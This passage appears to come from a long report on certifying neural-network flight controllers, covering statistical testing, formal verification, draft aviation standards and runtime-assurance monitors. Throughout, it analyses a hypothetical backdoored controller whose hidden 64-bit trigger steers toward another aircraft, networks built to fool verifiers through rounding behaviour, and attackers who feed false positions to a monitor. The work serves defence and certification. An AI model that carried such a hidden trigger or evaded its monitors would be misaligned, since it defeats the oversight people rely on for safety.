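The system fails in about 1.1% of cases. About 63% of these failures have a large negative x₁ and 37% a large positive x₁, with almost none in between. Some methods repeatedly move the test distribution towards the worst sample so far, so they can find failures on one side and miss those on the other. Helal and Elvira use many test distributions at once to avoid this. Gao and Karniadakis add a component that often produces extreme inputs, and reduce its share as the search proceeds. Both methods make testers less likely to miss a failure region, but neither can show that no region was missed. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that the weights they observe cannot rule out failures they have not seen.

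Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, offer a guarantee that holds even if the search missed something. They draw a share α of the tests from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the operational profile. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), and with confidence 1 − β the true failure probability is at most

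λ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results. In a million simulated flights of a small drone, this gave an upper limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary sampling. The true value was about 0.0137. The limit was sound even though the region they had learned left out some of the failures.

The last term means the guarantee requires too many tests to be practical for very rare failures. At 95% confidence, this term is at least 8.6/n however good the search is, while n ordinary tests without a failure support an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate. Certifying a rate of 10⁻⁹ would therefore take at least 8.6 billion tests. Importance sampling can certify that rate with far fewer tests only if the testers trust that the search has found every important region.

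### Failures with no near misses

Each of these methods needs a signal that a safe test came close to failing. Adaptive stress testing and subset simulation can use the miss distance, and the failure predictor uses the failures of weaker controllers. Uesato and colleagues explain that subset simulation would work poorly on their humanoid because their only signal was whether it fell. If all 20,000 tests in the first level pass, the method has no way to pick out the tenth that came closest to failing.

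Engineers can sometimes use data to learn a score that guides the search. Wang and colleagues train a network to map inputs so that failures lie close together, then score each input by its distance from that cluster. When they estimated how often a network misreads handwritten digits, their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with ordinary subset simulation. But the method needs labelled examples of failures, which don't exist for a failure nobody has seen. Their statistical guarantee also limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, not how far it can fall below it, which is the limit a safety argument needs.

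Near misses can guide a search toward the flaw in Case A, but the pattern in Case B produces none. If the steering in Case B shifted slightly with each matching bit, a tester could start from any input, flip the 64 bits one at a time and keep each change that increased the shift. This would reveal the whole pattern in 65 tests. Because the steering doesn't shift this way, the tester has to guess among 2⁶⁴ patterns.

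A tester who can see inside the network might recover the signal if the attacker used a single neuron to add up the matching bits. The sum would rise with each match, even while the neuron's output stayed at zero. The signature-based backdoors described earlier would not provide even this clue.

### Errors in the simulator

Directed search usually runs in a simulator, and its results depend on the simulator's accuracy. Every weight depends on the operational profile, so an error in the profile causes an error in the estimate. If the encounter in Case A occurs once in ten million flight hours but the traffic model makes it ten times rarer, the estimated failure rate will be ten times too low, however many tests the laboratory runs.

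Results also depend on the simulated physics. Dietrich and colleagues took starting positions and speeds from which, according to a simple model, a car should always be able to stop behind the car in front. The model assumed hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared. When they simulated braking at 3 metres per second squared, which is typical of highway driving, 0.845% of those starts ended in a collision.

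A search can also find failures that would hardly ever happen in reality. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. The simulator left out the earlier warning that real pilots receive about nearby traffic, so these failures should be even rarer than it predicted. The truck study based its position errors on an assumed upper limit on sensor error, not on measurements of real sensors. Warner and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same errors would cause a real truck to fail.

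## Can proof show that a harmful behaviour is absent?

A directed search can miss failures, so engineers must cover every input to show that a controller never does something harmful. They can run the controller on each input or use mathematics to check whole regions of inputs at once.

### Trying every input

How long exhaustive testing takes depends on the size of the controller's input. The table is for a small collision-avoidance network, assumed to run about 500 million times a second on one graphics processor, as in the earlier estimates.

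| Controller's input | Bits | One processor | A thousand processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 16-bit readings | 48 | 6.5 days | 9 minutes |
| Four 16-bit readings | 64 | 1,200 years | 1.2 years |
| Five 16-bit readings | 80 | 77 million years | 77,000 years |
| Eight 16-bit readings (Cases A and B) | 128 | 2 × 10²² years | 2 × 10¹⁹ years |

Each HCAS network has three inputs, so if these were 16-bit readings, an engineer could try every combination within a week.

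Exhaustive testing, where possible, has an advantage over mathematical proof because it runs the real program, including its rounding errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 pieces of neural-network code for testing verification tools and uses exhaustive testing to establish some of the correct answers.

### How a verifier works

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that every input in the region meets the condition. Most verifiers follow roughly these steps:

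1. Work out the lowest and highest value each neuron can take anywhere in the region, layer by layer, ending with the output.
2. If even the most extreme output meets the condition, the proof is complete.
3. If not, look for an actual input that breaks the condition. One such counterexample settles the question.
4. If there is no counterexample so far, the bounds may simply be too loose. Split the problem into cases, for example one with a certain neuron on and one with it off, and repeat the steps for each.

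Each split tightens the bounds. Once every neuron in a case is fixed as on or off, a standard solver can find the output's exact maximum.

The three-neuron network shows how this works. It should output its input, s, but its output is wrong when s falls in a window two millionths wide. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output is at most 1 for every s between 0 and 1.

The first neuron's value lies between 0 and 0.5, and the ranges of the other two are almost the same. If the verifier treats the three as independent, the highest possible output is about 5 million. This is far too loose to prove anything, so it splits the problem. Three neurons have eight on-off combinations, but these three always switch on in the same order as s rises, so only four combinations can occur:

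| Range of s | Neurons on | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | None | s | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.500001 | First | s + 5,000,000 (s − 0.5) | 5.500001 |
| 0.500001 to 0.500002 | First and second | s + 5,000,000 (0.500002 − s) | 5.500001 |
| 0.500002 to 1 | All | s | 1 |

The second row refutes the property, with s = 0.500001 as the counterexample. If the engineer had asked whether the output is always at most 6, the same four rows would have proved it.

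The output exceeds 1 on an interval about 1.8 millionths wide, so random testing would need about 560,000 tries on average to find it. A narrower interval would take more tries, but the verifier would still have only four cases to check.

### The first proofs about collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not prove that a neural-network version had no faults between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of a prototype made of 45 networks. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons across six hidden layers. It scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Earlier verifiers had handled only networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer.

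| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| In one kind of encounter with an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
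| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided checking most of them by splitting on a neuron only after repeated attempts to make its value consistent failed. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to fix the rest as on or off. The 41 proofs in the first row still took 1.5 million splits.

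The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The 35 refutations, however, arose because the property was stricter than it needed to be. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable even with a distant intruder.

Larger regions took much longer to check. Reluplex needed 6 seconds to show that small changes around one chosen input would not alter the advisory when the region was the smallest tested, and four hours when it was ten times as wide in every direction.

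Larger networks were also harder to verify. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied a network with 84 inputs that suggests how a car should move on a highway. They wanted to show that it never suggests moving left at high speed when another vehicle is on the left. Finding the highest sideways speed the network could suggest took 5 seconds with layers of 10 neurons and 3.7 hours with layers of 50. With layers of 60, the solver ran out of time before finding the maximum, but it could prove in three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. Some networks trained on the same data had the safety property and others did not, so a developer who retrains a controller needs a new proof.

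### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. Three of the tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. The questions include all those on which Reluplex had timed out.

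The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Some of its results were:

| Type of network | Weights and biases | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | Not given | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all refuted |
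| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

These percentages do not predict success on a new controller, because the people who propose the questions choose their difficulty. Network size alone is also a poor guide, because the ACAS Xu proofs cover whole classes of encounters, while those for VGG-16 cover small changes to individual pictures. The vision transformers in the competition, which use the same basic design as language models, had only about 70,000 weights and biases because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible.

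Two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote a verifier called vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. They entered it in the competition, where it came second. It settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

### Why some proofs never finish

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying this kind of network is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose that q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 1 for true or 0 for false. A single neuron is enough to compute

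y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A puzzle with n such clauses has a solution exactly when the n values of y can add up to n. To prove that they never do, a verifier has to show that the puzzle has no solution.

This limit applies to the worst case, and many puzzles are easy. The 2026 competition included 100 puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. But cryptographers choose puzzles that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. If a controller contains the signature-based backdoor described earlier, a verifier can show that the controller is unsafe only by finding an input with a valid signature, which amounts to forging the signature. A correct verifier would run out of time without declaring the controller safe.

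An attacker might also slow verification without using cryptography. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. On the competition's ReluSplitter benchmark, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 120 questions, while another verifier, Bright, settled 82. A regulator could refuse any controller without a completed proof. This would stop such attacks but also exclude harmless controllers that are hard to verify.

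### What a completed proof excludes

Suppose an engineer proves that the controller in Case B never turns left when its readings place the intruder on the left within 10,000 feet, whatever the other readings are. Then no pattern of bits in that region can cause a left turn, however rare the pattern is and whether or not someone planted it or it contains a signature. The proof does not depend on an operational profile or a confidence level, so an attacker who chooses the inputs cannot weaken it. It would also rule out the flaw in Case A if the unusual encounter lies in that region.

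If the controller has no memory, the proof also covers sequential triggers, because the engineer has already checked every decision a sequence could contain. A controller with memory needs a proof that also covers its possible internal states.

The proof does not cover an intruder at 10,001 feet or a trigger that makes the controller fly straight instead of turning left. It also applies only to the readings the controller receives, not to the aircraft's true positions. If an attacker broadcasts a false position, the controller can respond correctly to that reading and still steer into a real aircraft.

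If Case B used a single neuron to add up its 64 matching bits, verification would find the trigger easily. To calculate the neuron's highest possible value, the verifier sets each bit to whichever value raises the sum. That takes 64 choices instead of 2⁶⁴ guesses, and the chosen bits form the trigger.

The competition offers some evidence on better-hidden triggers. In one benchmark, the designers planted counterexamples that a standard gradient-based search would be unlikely to find. A simple tool using such a search found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN also gave one wrong answer on this benchmark, its only one in the main track.

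### From one decision to a whole flight

The ACAS Xu proofs concern single decisions. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that proving the advisories actually prevent collisions would require another method. In closed-loop verification, engineers analyse the controller and the vehicle together over time. They start with a set of possible positions and speeds, bound the controller's outputs for that set, and use equations of motion to bound where the vehicle could be a moment later. They repeat this from each new set and check that none includes a collision.

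The main difficulty is that the bounds can grow at every step. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre line and at each step the controller moves it by −x/2. The distance halves every time, so a vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the line is within a millimetre of it after ten steps. But a simple verifier records only that x is between −1 and 1 and that the movement is between −0.5 and 0.5. Because it doesn't record that the movement depends on x, it calculates that the vehicle could be up to 1.5 metres away after one step and 58 metres away after ten. These bounds are too wide to prove that the controller is safe.

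Verifiers such as CORA and NNV describe the set of positions with more complicated shapes that preserve some of these links. They could remove the error entirely in this example, but real networks are nonlinear at every neuron and real vehicles don't move in simple proportion to their controls, so the verifier normally has to overestimate a little at each step. Engineers can split the starting set into smaller pieces to reduce the growth of this error, but a long journey may need an enormous number of pieces.

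Verifiers can avoid following the vehicle through time by finding a set of states that it can never leave. They have to prove that all the states in the set are safe and that, from any of them, the controller keeps the vehicle in the set for one more step. The same argument then applies to every later step. The competition included 12 questions of this kind, with two to six quantities describing the state. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six.

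A related method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls as the vehicle moves, so the vehicle cannot leave a region where the number is low. Two tools settled all 80 competition questions about such a function for a small simulated drone, and no other tool proved any. These proofs apply only to the equations of motion the engineers supplied. In the drone benchmark, those equations were a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's physics.

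### Properties nobody can write down

Verification requires a mathematical description of the inputs and of the behaviour to exclude. Collision avoidance can be described this way because distance and bearing are numbers. To prove that a car never drives at a pedestrian, an engineer would have to define mathematically which camera images contain a pedestrian, and nobody has such a definition. Cheng and colleagues point out that part of a network's specification exists only implicitly, in its training data.

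Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower, that small changes to the pixels of a correctly classified photograph cannot alter the network's answer. In the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, each picture consists of 3,072 colour values, and each value may change by at most one step out of 256. A proof for one picture covers about one in 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ of all possible pictures. Another benchmark covers movements of an indoor camera, some of them only a hundredth of a millimetre. A printed patch on the floor would be far outside the range covered by either benchmark.

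Engineers can cover more by attaching a second network that generates camera images. One benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about it. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it cannot produce images of a printed patch, the controller could have a complete set of proofs and still contain a backdoor that such a patch triggers.

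### When the machine does not compute the proved network

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. The narrow-window network shows how much this can matter. At s = 0.95, well outside the window, the fourth row of the table guarantees an output of 0.95. To get it, the network multiplies its three neurons by 5 million, −10 million and 5 million, and the results should cancel. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, rounding each product before adding, they come to 2,250,000, −4,499,989.5 and 2,249,989.75, which leaves 0.25. The output is then 1.2 if the program adds s last and 1.25 if it adds s first. An engineer who had proved that the output never exceeds 1 in this range would be wrong about the real program. (With 64-bit numbers the error is less than a millionth.)

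Rounding can also affect honestly trained networks, though few have weights this large. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images for which a verifier had wrongly guaranteed that no small change would alter a trained network's answer. They looked for cases where the guarantee only just held, so that a tiny numerical error could reverse the result. Different ways of running the same network produced different numerical errors, so each needed its own search.

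An attacker who designs the network can build it to fool the verifier. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues did this by exploiting rounding errors in the verifier's own solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that careful arithmetic in the verifier does not fully solve the problem. They built networks that are safe in exact arithmetic but change their outputs when run with a particular number format or order of additions. The change is triggered by how the computer does the arithmetic rather than by the input, much as Volkswagen's software responded to the test conditions. All the verifiers the researchers tested missed the harmful behaviour.

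One remedy is to verify the calculation as the deployed computer performs it. Jia and Rinard recommend modelling its rounding exactly or conservatively, or using networks that use only whole numbers. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit. Research on proofs for ordinary floating-point programs continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

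Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition's main track, one tool had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another had 58. The organisers can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple check for a claimed proof. In the long term, they aim to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it less important whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

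Aircraft makers also have to show that the installed network matches the one they verified. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) describe a network at four levels of detail: the mathematics, the number format, the exact order of operations, and how the hardware carries them out. A match at the last level means the outputs are identical, bit for bit. At the other levels, they propose leaving a safety margin larger than the difference between the two versions. If the output must not exceed 1 and the versions can differ by up to 0.3, for example, the engineer would have to prove that the verified network's output never exceeds 0.7. Valot and colleagues measure the difference on a set of sample inputs, but a proof about every input carries over to the installed network only if the limit on the difference also holds for every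 input.

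## What do regulators accept when absence cannot be shown?

A mathematical proof can rule out a harmful behaviour only if engineers can define that behaviour precisely and a verifier can finish the proof. If a learned system in aviation fails either condition, regulators can keep it out of jobs where a failure could kill people, or engineers can add a simpler, verified system that takes over when the learned one becomes dangerous. Carmakers rely more on a written safety argument and on monitoring their vehicles in service.

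### Keeping learned systems out of the most dangerous jobs

Aviation has no published standard for learned systems, but a joint committee of two standards bodies, Europe's EUROCAE and America's SAE International, has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to set out industrial best practice for such systems. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer urge the FAA and EASA to accept it, as both did with DO-178C. All three authors work for aerospace companies, which would otherwise have to certify the same product twice.

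SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, describes a first issue that covers only supervised learning completed before the system enters service, which excludes models that keep learning in flight. The first issue goes no higher than design assurance level C, where the worst effect of a failure is "major". If the safety assessment finds that a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, developers cannot use the standard. The committee left reinforcement learning to a second issue and excluded information security and human factors from the first.

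The limit to level C brings the required failure rates closer to what testing can demonstrate. The FAA's limit for a major failure condition is about one in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred aircraft flying continuously would complete in about four months. A catastrophic condition would take three billion hours. (Regulators do not apply these rates to software directly, but the rates show how much more evidence the higher levels would need.)

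The limit also reduces the damage a backdoor can do. If the safety assessment is right, a level C function can give the wrong output at the worst possible moment without bringing down the aircraft. But these assessments treat failures as random events on one aircraft, and an attacker might trigger the same failure on many at once. The controller in Cases A and B can steer into another aircraft, so the draft standard provides no way to approve it.

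The committee has not yet published the standard, ED-324. It was aiming for June 2026, but a first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. In early December 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The committee plans to publish in June 2027 an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

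### The W-shaped process

The draft standard and EASA's guidance are both based on learning assurance. EASA defines this as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must also meet its requirements and handle new or slightly altered inputs.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. For a learned system they draw two connected Vs, which make a W. Roughly, the steps are:

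1. Write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain.
2. Collect and label data, check its quality, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. Train the model, using the validation set to compare designs.
4. Check the trained model against its requirements, using the test set.
5. Convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and check that the conversion has not made it worse.
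6. Test the installed component, first by itself and then as part of the whole system.

The first four steps make up the added V. From step 5 onwards, developers use existing standards such as DO-178C for the software that runs the model.

The test data must be independent, but only in the sense that developers did not use it to train the model. It can come from the same collection as the training data and have the same gaps. Even a perfectly representative sample of a million flight hours would have only a 10% chance of including the unusual encounter in Case A.

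EASA also asks for "generalisation bounds", which are numerical limits on how much worse a model performs on new inputs than on its training data. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA considers the limits from statistical theory too loose for most large networks. The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper splits this objective into one for limits calculated in advance and one for limits checked on the trained model.

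### Would the process expose a backdoor?

The committee listed unintended behaviour among its main concerns before it began writing the standard. It aims to limit this behaviour through disciplined development, but the draft does not require developers to show that none exists. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The controller in Case B would meet any such threshold, because an ordinary test set would almost certainly not contain the pattern.

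The test set may even hide the attack. If someone tampers with the data before developers split it into training and test sets, some test examples will contain the trigger and be labeled with the attacker's wrong answer. The test will then count the backdoored network's wrong answers on those examples as correct.

The data check in step 2 is the most likely to catch the attack, because EASA expects developers to verify that labels are correct. In Usman and colleagues' digit experiment, 1% of the training images carried the trigger. An inspector who independently relabelled 300 random examples from that set would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If the attacker altered only one example in 10,000, the inspector would need to check about 30,000 for the same chance.

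Checking labels won't reveal an attack that altered the weights after training. However, the process requires records that link the delivered model to a known data set and training setup. If training gives exactly the same result each time, an independent team could use these records to repeat it and compare the weights. No requirement in the draft, as the committee has described it, would reliably expose the trigger in Case B.

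### How EASA and the FAA differ

EASA is writing general requirements before applying them to products, while the FAA is approving individual products and expects to generalise later.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 shares tasks with a person who oversees it, and Level 3 works with little or no human involvement during operation. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. A controller that makes ten steering decisions a second is close to Level 3 in practice, because no pilot could review each one.

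In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, with reinforcement learning to follow. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to each branch of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

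EASA's Concept Paper is guidance rather than law, and it goes further than the proposed rules. EASA released the proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations where nobody is present.

The FAA uses "issue papers" to agree with an individual applicant on the evidence that a particular product needs. In its 2024 roadmap for assuring the safety of AI in aircraft, the FAA favours starting with less critical functions and with models that no longer change once installed. It suggests gaining experience with drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights.

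| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | General guidance, then rules | Individual products |
| Most critical learned systems | Initially none at level A or B | Start low, for example at level D |
| Learning methods so far | Supervised first; reinforcement learning in draft guidance | Models that stay fixed after training |
| "Unintended behaviour" means | Unexpected operation contrary to the intended function | Output for inputs outside the operational design domain |

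The last row matters for Case B because the trigger consists of valid sensor readings and so lies inside the operational design domain. The turn towards the intruder would therefore count as an error in the intended behaviour under the FAA's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues report from the agency's meetings with industry. Testers would look for such an error by measuring the model's average error, which a mistake on one input in 2⁶⁴ would not visibly change.

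The FAA also expects applicants to cover the range of valid inputs with data. Suppose a developer divides the range of each of the controller's eight readings into ten parts and collects one example for every combination. That takes 100 million examples, and each combination still contains about 3 × 10³⁰ inputs. The FAA looks at sensitivity too, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A tester would find the trigger in Case B this way only by starting one bit away from it and changing exactly the right bit.

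Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The criticism is reasonable for accidental errors, because a team can follow every step and still produce a poor network. It is weaker for backdoors, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every practical test of the finished model. Records of who handled the data and weights may therefore be better evidence against backdoors than more testing.

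The FAA has also sponsored work on a different approach. In a 2026 report, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the "Overarching Properties", three broad goals that engineers can use in place of a long list of required activities, to aerospace systems that use AI. The first two concern choosing the right behaviour and implementing it correctly. The third, innocuity, requires that anything in the system beyond the intended behaviour does no unacceptable harm. This comes closest to requiring that a backdoor be absent or harmless, but it doesn't supply a test, so engineers would still need a proof, or a design that contains the harm, to show that they had met it.

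Neither regulator's published approach includes a requirement that would reliably expose Case B, but in a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions that could lead to a fuller investigation. It suggests asking whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, how the operator will detect cyber threats after deployment, and what may need independent assessment. It also warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough.

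### A neural network that recommends cruising altitudes

The FAA's best-known case is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that suggests the best altitude for a flight. Collins replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power with a small neural network. It chose this function for a trial because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice and a failure would have at most a minor effect, which makes the function level D.

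Collins began with a paper for the FAA that described the network, its intended use and its operational design domain. The paper also explained the source of the training data, how the company trained the network, and which test results showed that the network met its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The FAA did not relax its requirements, even though the network was only one part of a larger product.

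Bezzecchi and colleagues (one of whom, Darren Cofer, works for Collins) present the case as proof that developers can certify learned systems under existing processes. The case does show this for level D, but it did not involve the hardest problems. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at that level, so it did not matter that coverage means little for a neural network. The older algorithm could also provide correct answers to compare with the network's, and a runway or pedestrian detector would have no such reference.

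A trigger like the one in Case B could have gone unnoticed in this approval. It would have caused a poor altitude recommendation, which a pilot could reject and which at worst would waste fuel or add to the crew's workload. The FAA could accept the network without knowing whether it had hidden triggers because they would have made little difference to safety.

### Letting a simpler system take over

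Runtime assurance is meant for functions where a wrong output could cause an accident. Engineers assume that the learned controller may do something dangerous and build three parts around it:

- a monitor that checks whether the vehicle is still safe
- a backup controller, simple enough to verify by conventional means
- a switching rule that determines when the backup takes over

*GURU* (2026) traces this design, called the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and notes its use in aircraft flight control. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to keep the vehicle safe or return it to safety, so it doesn't have to perform as well as the learned controller.

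The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 200 feet per second, and the backup on one of them turns it at three degrees per second, a common rate. To pass at least 500 feet from the other aircraft, it must begin the turn about ten seconds before they would meet, when they are roughly 4,000 feet apart. If it began when they were 2,000 feet apart, it would move only about 130 feet sideways in the time left.

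The monitor also has to allow for what the learned controller might do before the next check. At ten checks a second, the aircraft come 40 feet closer between checks, and the controller may be turning the wrong way. To be safe, the monitor must switch to the backup if any command the controller could give before the next check might lead to a position the backup could not escape. These positions can be calculated before or during the flight.

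With such a rule, it no longer matters how rare the trigger in Case B is. When the pattern appears and the controller turns towards the intruder, the monitor responds to the positions of the aircraft, whatever caused the turn, so it would respond in the same way to the flaw in Case A. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says the learned part "may still contain surprises" and relies on the architecture to keep them from affecting safety. It cites ASTM F3269, an industry standard for limiting the flight behaviour of drones that contain complex functions.

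Runtime assurance does not require testers to find a trigger before the aircraft enters service. If someone later uses the trigger, the monitor can record its intervention, and investigators can examine the sensor readings from just before it.

The FAA has not yet made this design a general route to approval for learned controllers. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research for the agency from 2021 to 2024, assesses runtime assurance alongside other techniques. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and concludes that both must advance significantly before learned systems can safely take on critical roles.

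### How much the monitor and backup must carry

Let d be the probability per flight hour that the learned controller does something dangerous. Let m, s and b be the probabilities that, when this happens, the monitor misses it, the switch fails, or the backup fails to prevent an accident. The probability of an accident per flight hour is then at most

d × (m + s + b)

For a catastrophic failure condition, this must be no more than about 10⁻⁹. The table shows how reliable the protection must therefore be, and how many failure-free trials are needed to support that figure by the rule of three.

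| How often the learned controller is dangerous | Permitted value of m + s + b | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 flight hours | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| Once in 1,000 flight hours | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| Every flight hour | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

If the controller's faults are accidental and testers have measured how often they occur, engineers might justify one of the first two rows. They would still have to show that the monitor works well in the encounters that the controller mishandles. If the controller may contain a backdoor, they cannot use a measured rate, because an attacker decides when it fails. It is prudent to assume that it fails whenever it can. This sets d to 1, so the monitor, switch and backup have to meet the whole target.

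The same assumption removes the benefit of Littlewood and Rushby's argument about a backup that may be perfect. If the primary is certain to fail and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the upper bound on the pair's probability of failure is also 1%.

The FAA also bans single failures that are catastrophic. If engineers assume that the learned controller is dangerous, losing its only monitor could by itself cause an accident, so they would need at least two monitors on separate hardware. Identical monitors, however, would share any programming mistake. *GURU* reports that the nuclear industry considers such shared software faults its main concern about digital control systems, and that the established defence is to use separately designed versions.

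Runtime assurance therefore keeps the same safety target but applies it to software that engineers know how to certify. A monitor that compares positions and speeds can be short enough for a person to read. Its developers can trace each line to a requirement, measure MC/DC and perhaps prove the program correct.

### When a monitor does not help

A monitor needs a definition of danger that it can check. Two aircraft are in danger when they are too close or will soon be, and a few lines of code can calculate this from their positions. Nobody can write such a rule for spotting a pedestrian in a camera image, so a monitor for a car that relies on cameras would also need a neural network, which would have the same problem of hidden failures.

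The monitor also needs a safe alternative to switch to. A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause the crash it was meant to prevent. Even when a safe alternative exists, there may be no time to use it, for example when the sensors first detect another aircraft 2,000 feet ahead. A monitor can also be too cautious. Near a busy airport, aircraft often pass safely within 4,000 feet of each other, and a backup that turned away each time would disrupt traffic and could create new conflicts.

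The monitor can also receive the same false information as the controller. Suppose an attacker broadcasts a false position that contains the trigger in Case B. A monitor that uses the same broadcast can still prevent a collision if it also tracks the real aircraft. But if the false position replaces the real one, both the controller and the monitor will have the wrong position for that aircraft. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) argues that existing guarantees assume the monitor's measurement errors are zero or random, and that errors introduced by an attacker are neither. A monitor with its own radar would be harder to deceive, but the radar would add cost and weight.

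### A table of corrections

Engineers who already have a table of correct answers can guard against a network's errors without defining danger or adding a backup controller. The "safety net" that Christensen and colleagues built for HCAS stores the inputs that the network gets wrong, along with the correct answers. If an encounter is in that table, the program uses the stored answer, and otherwise it uses the network's.

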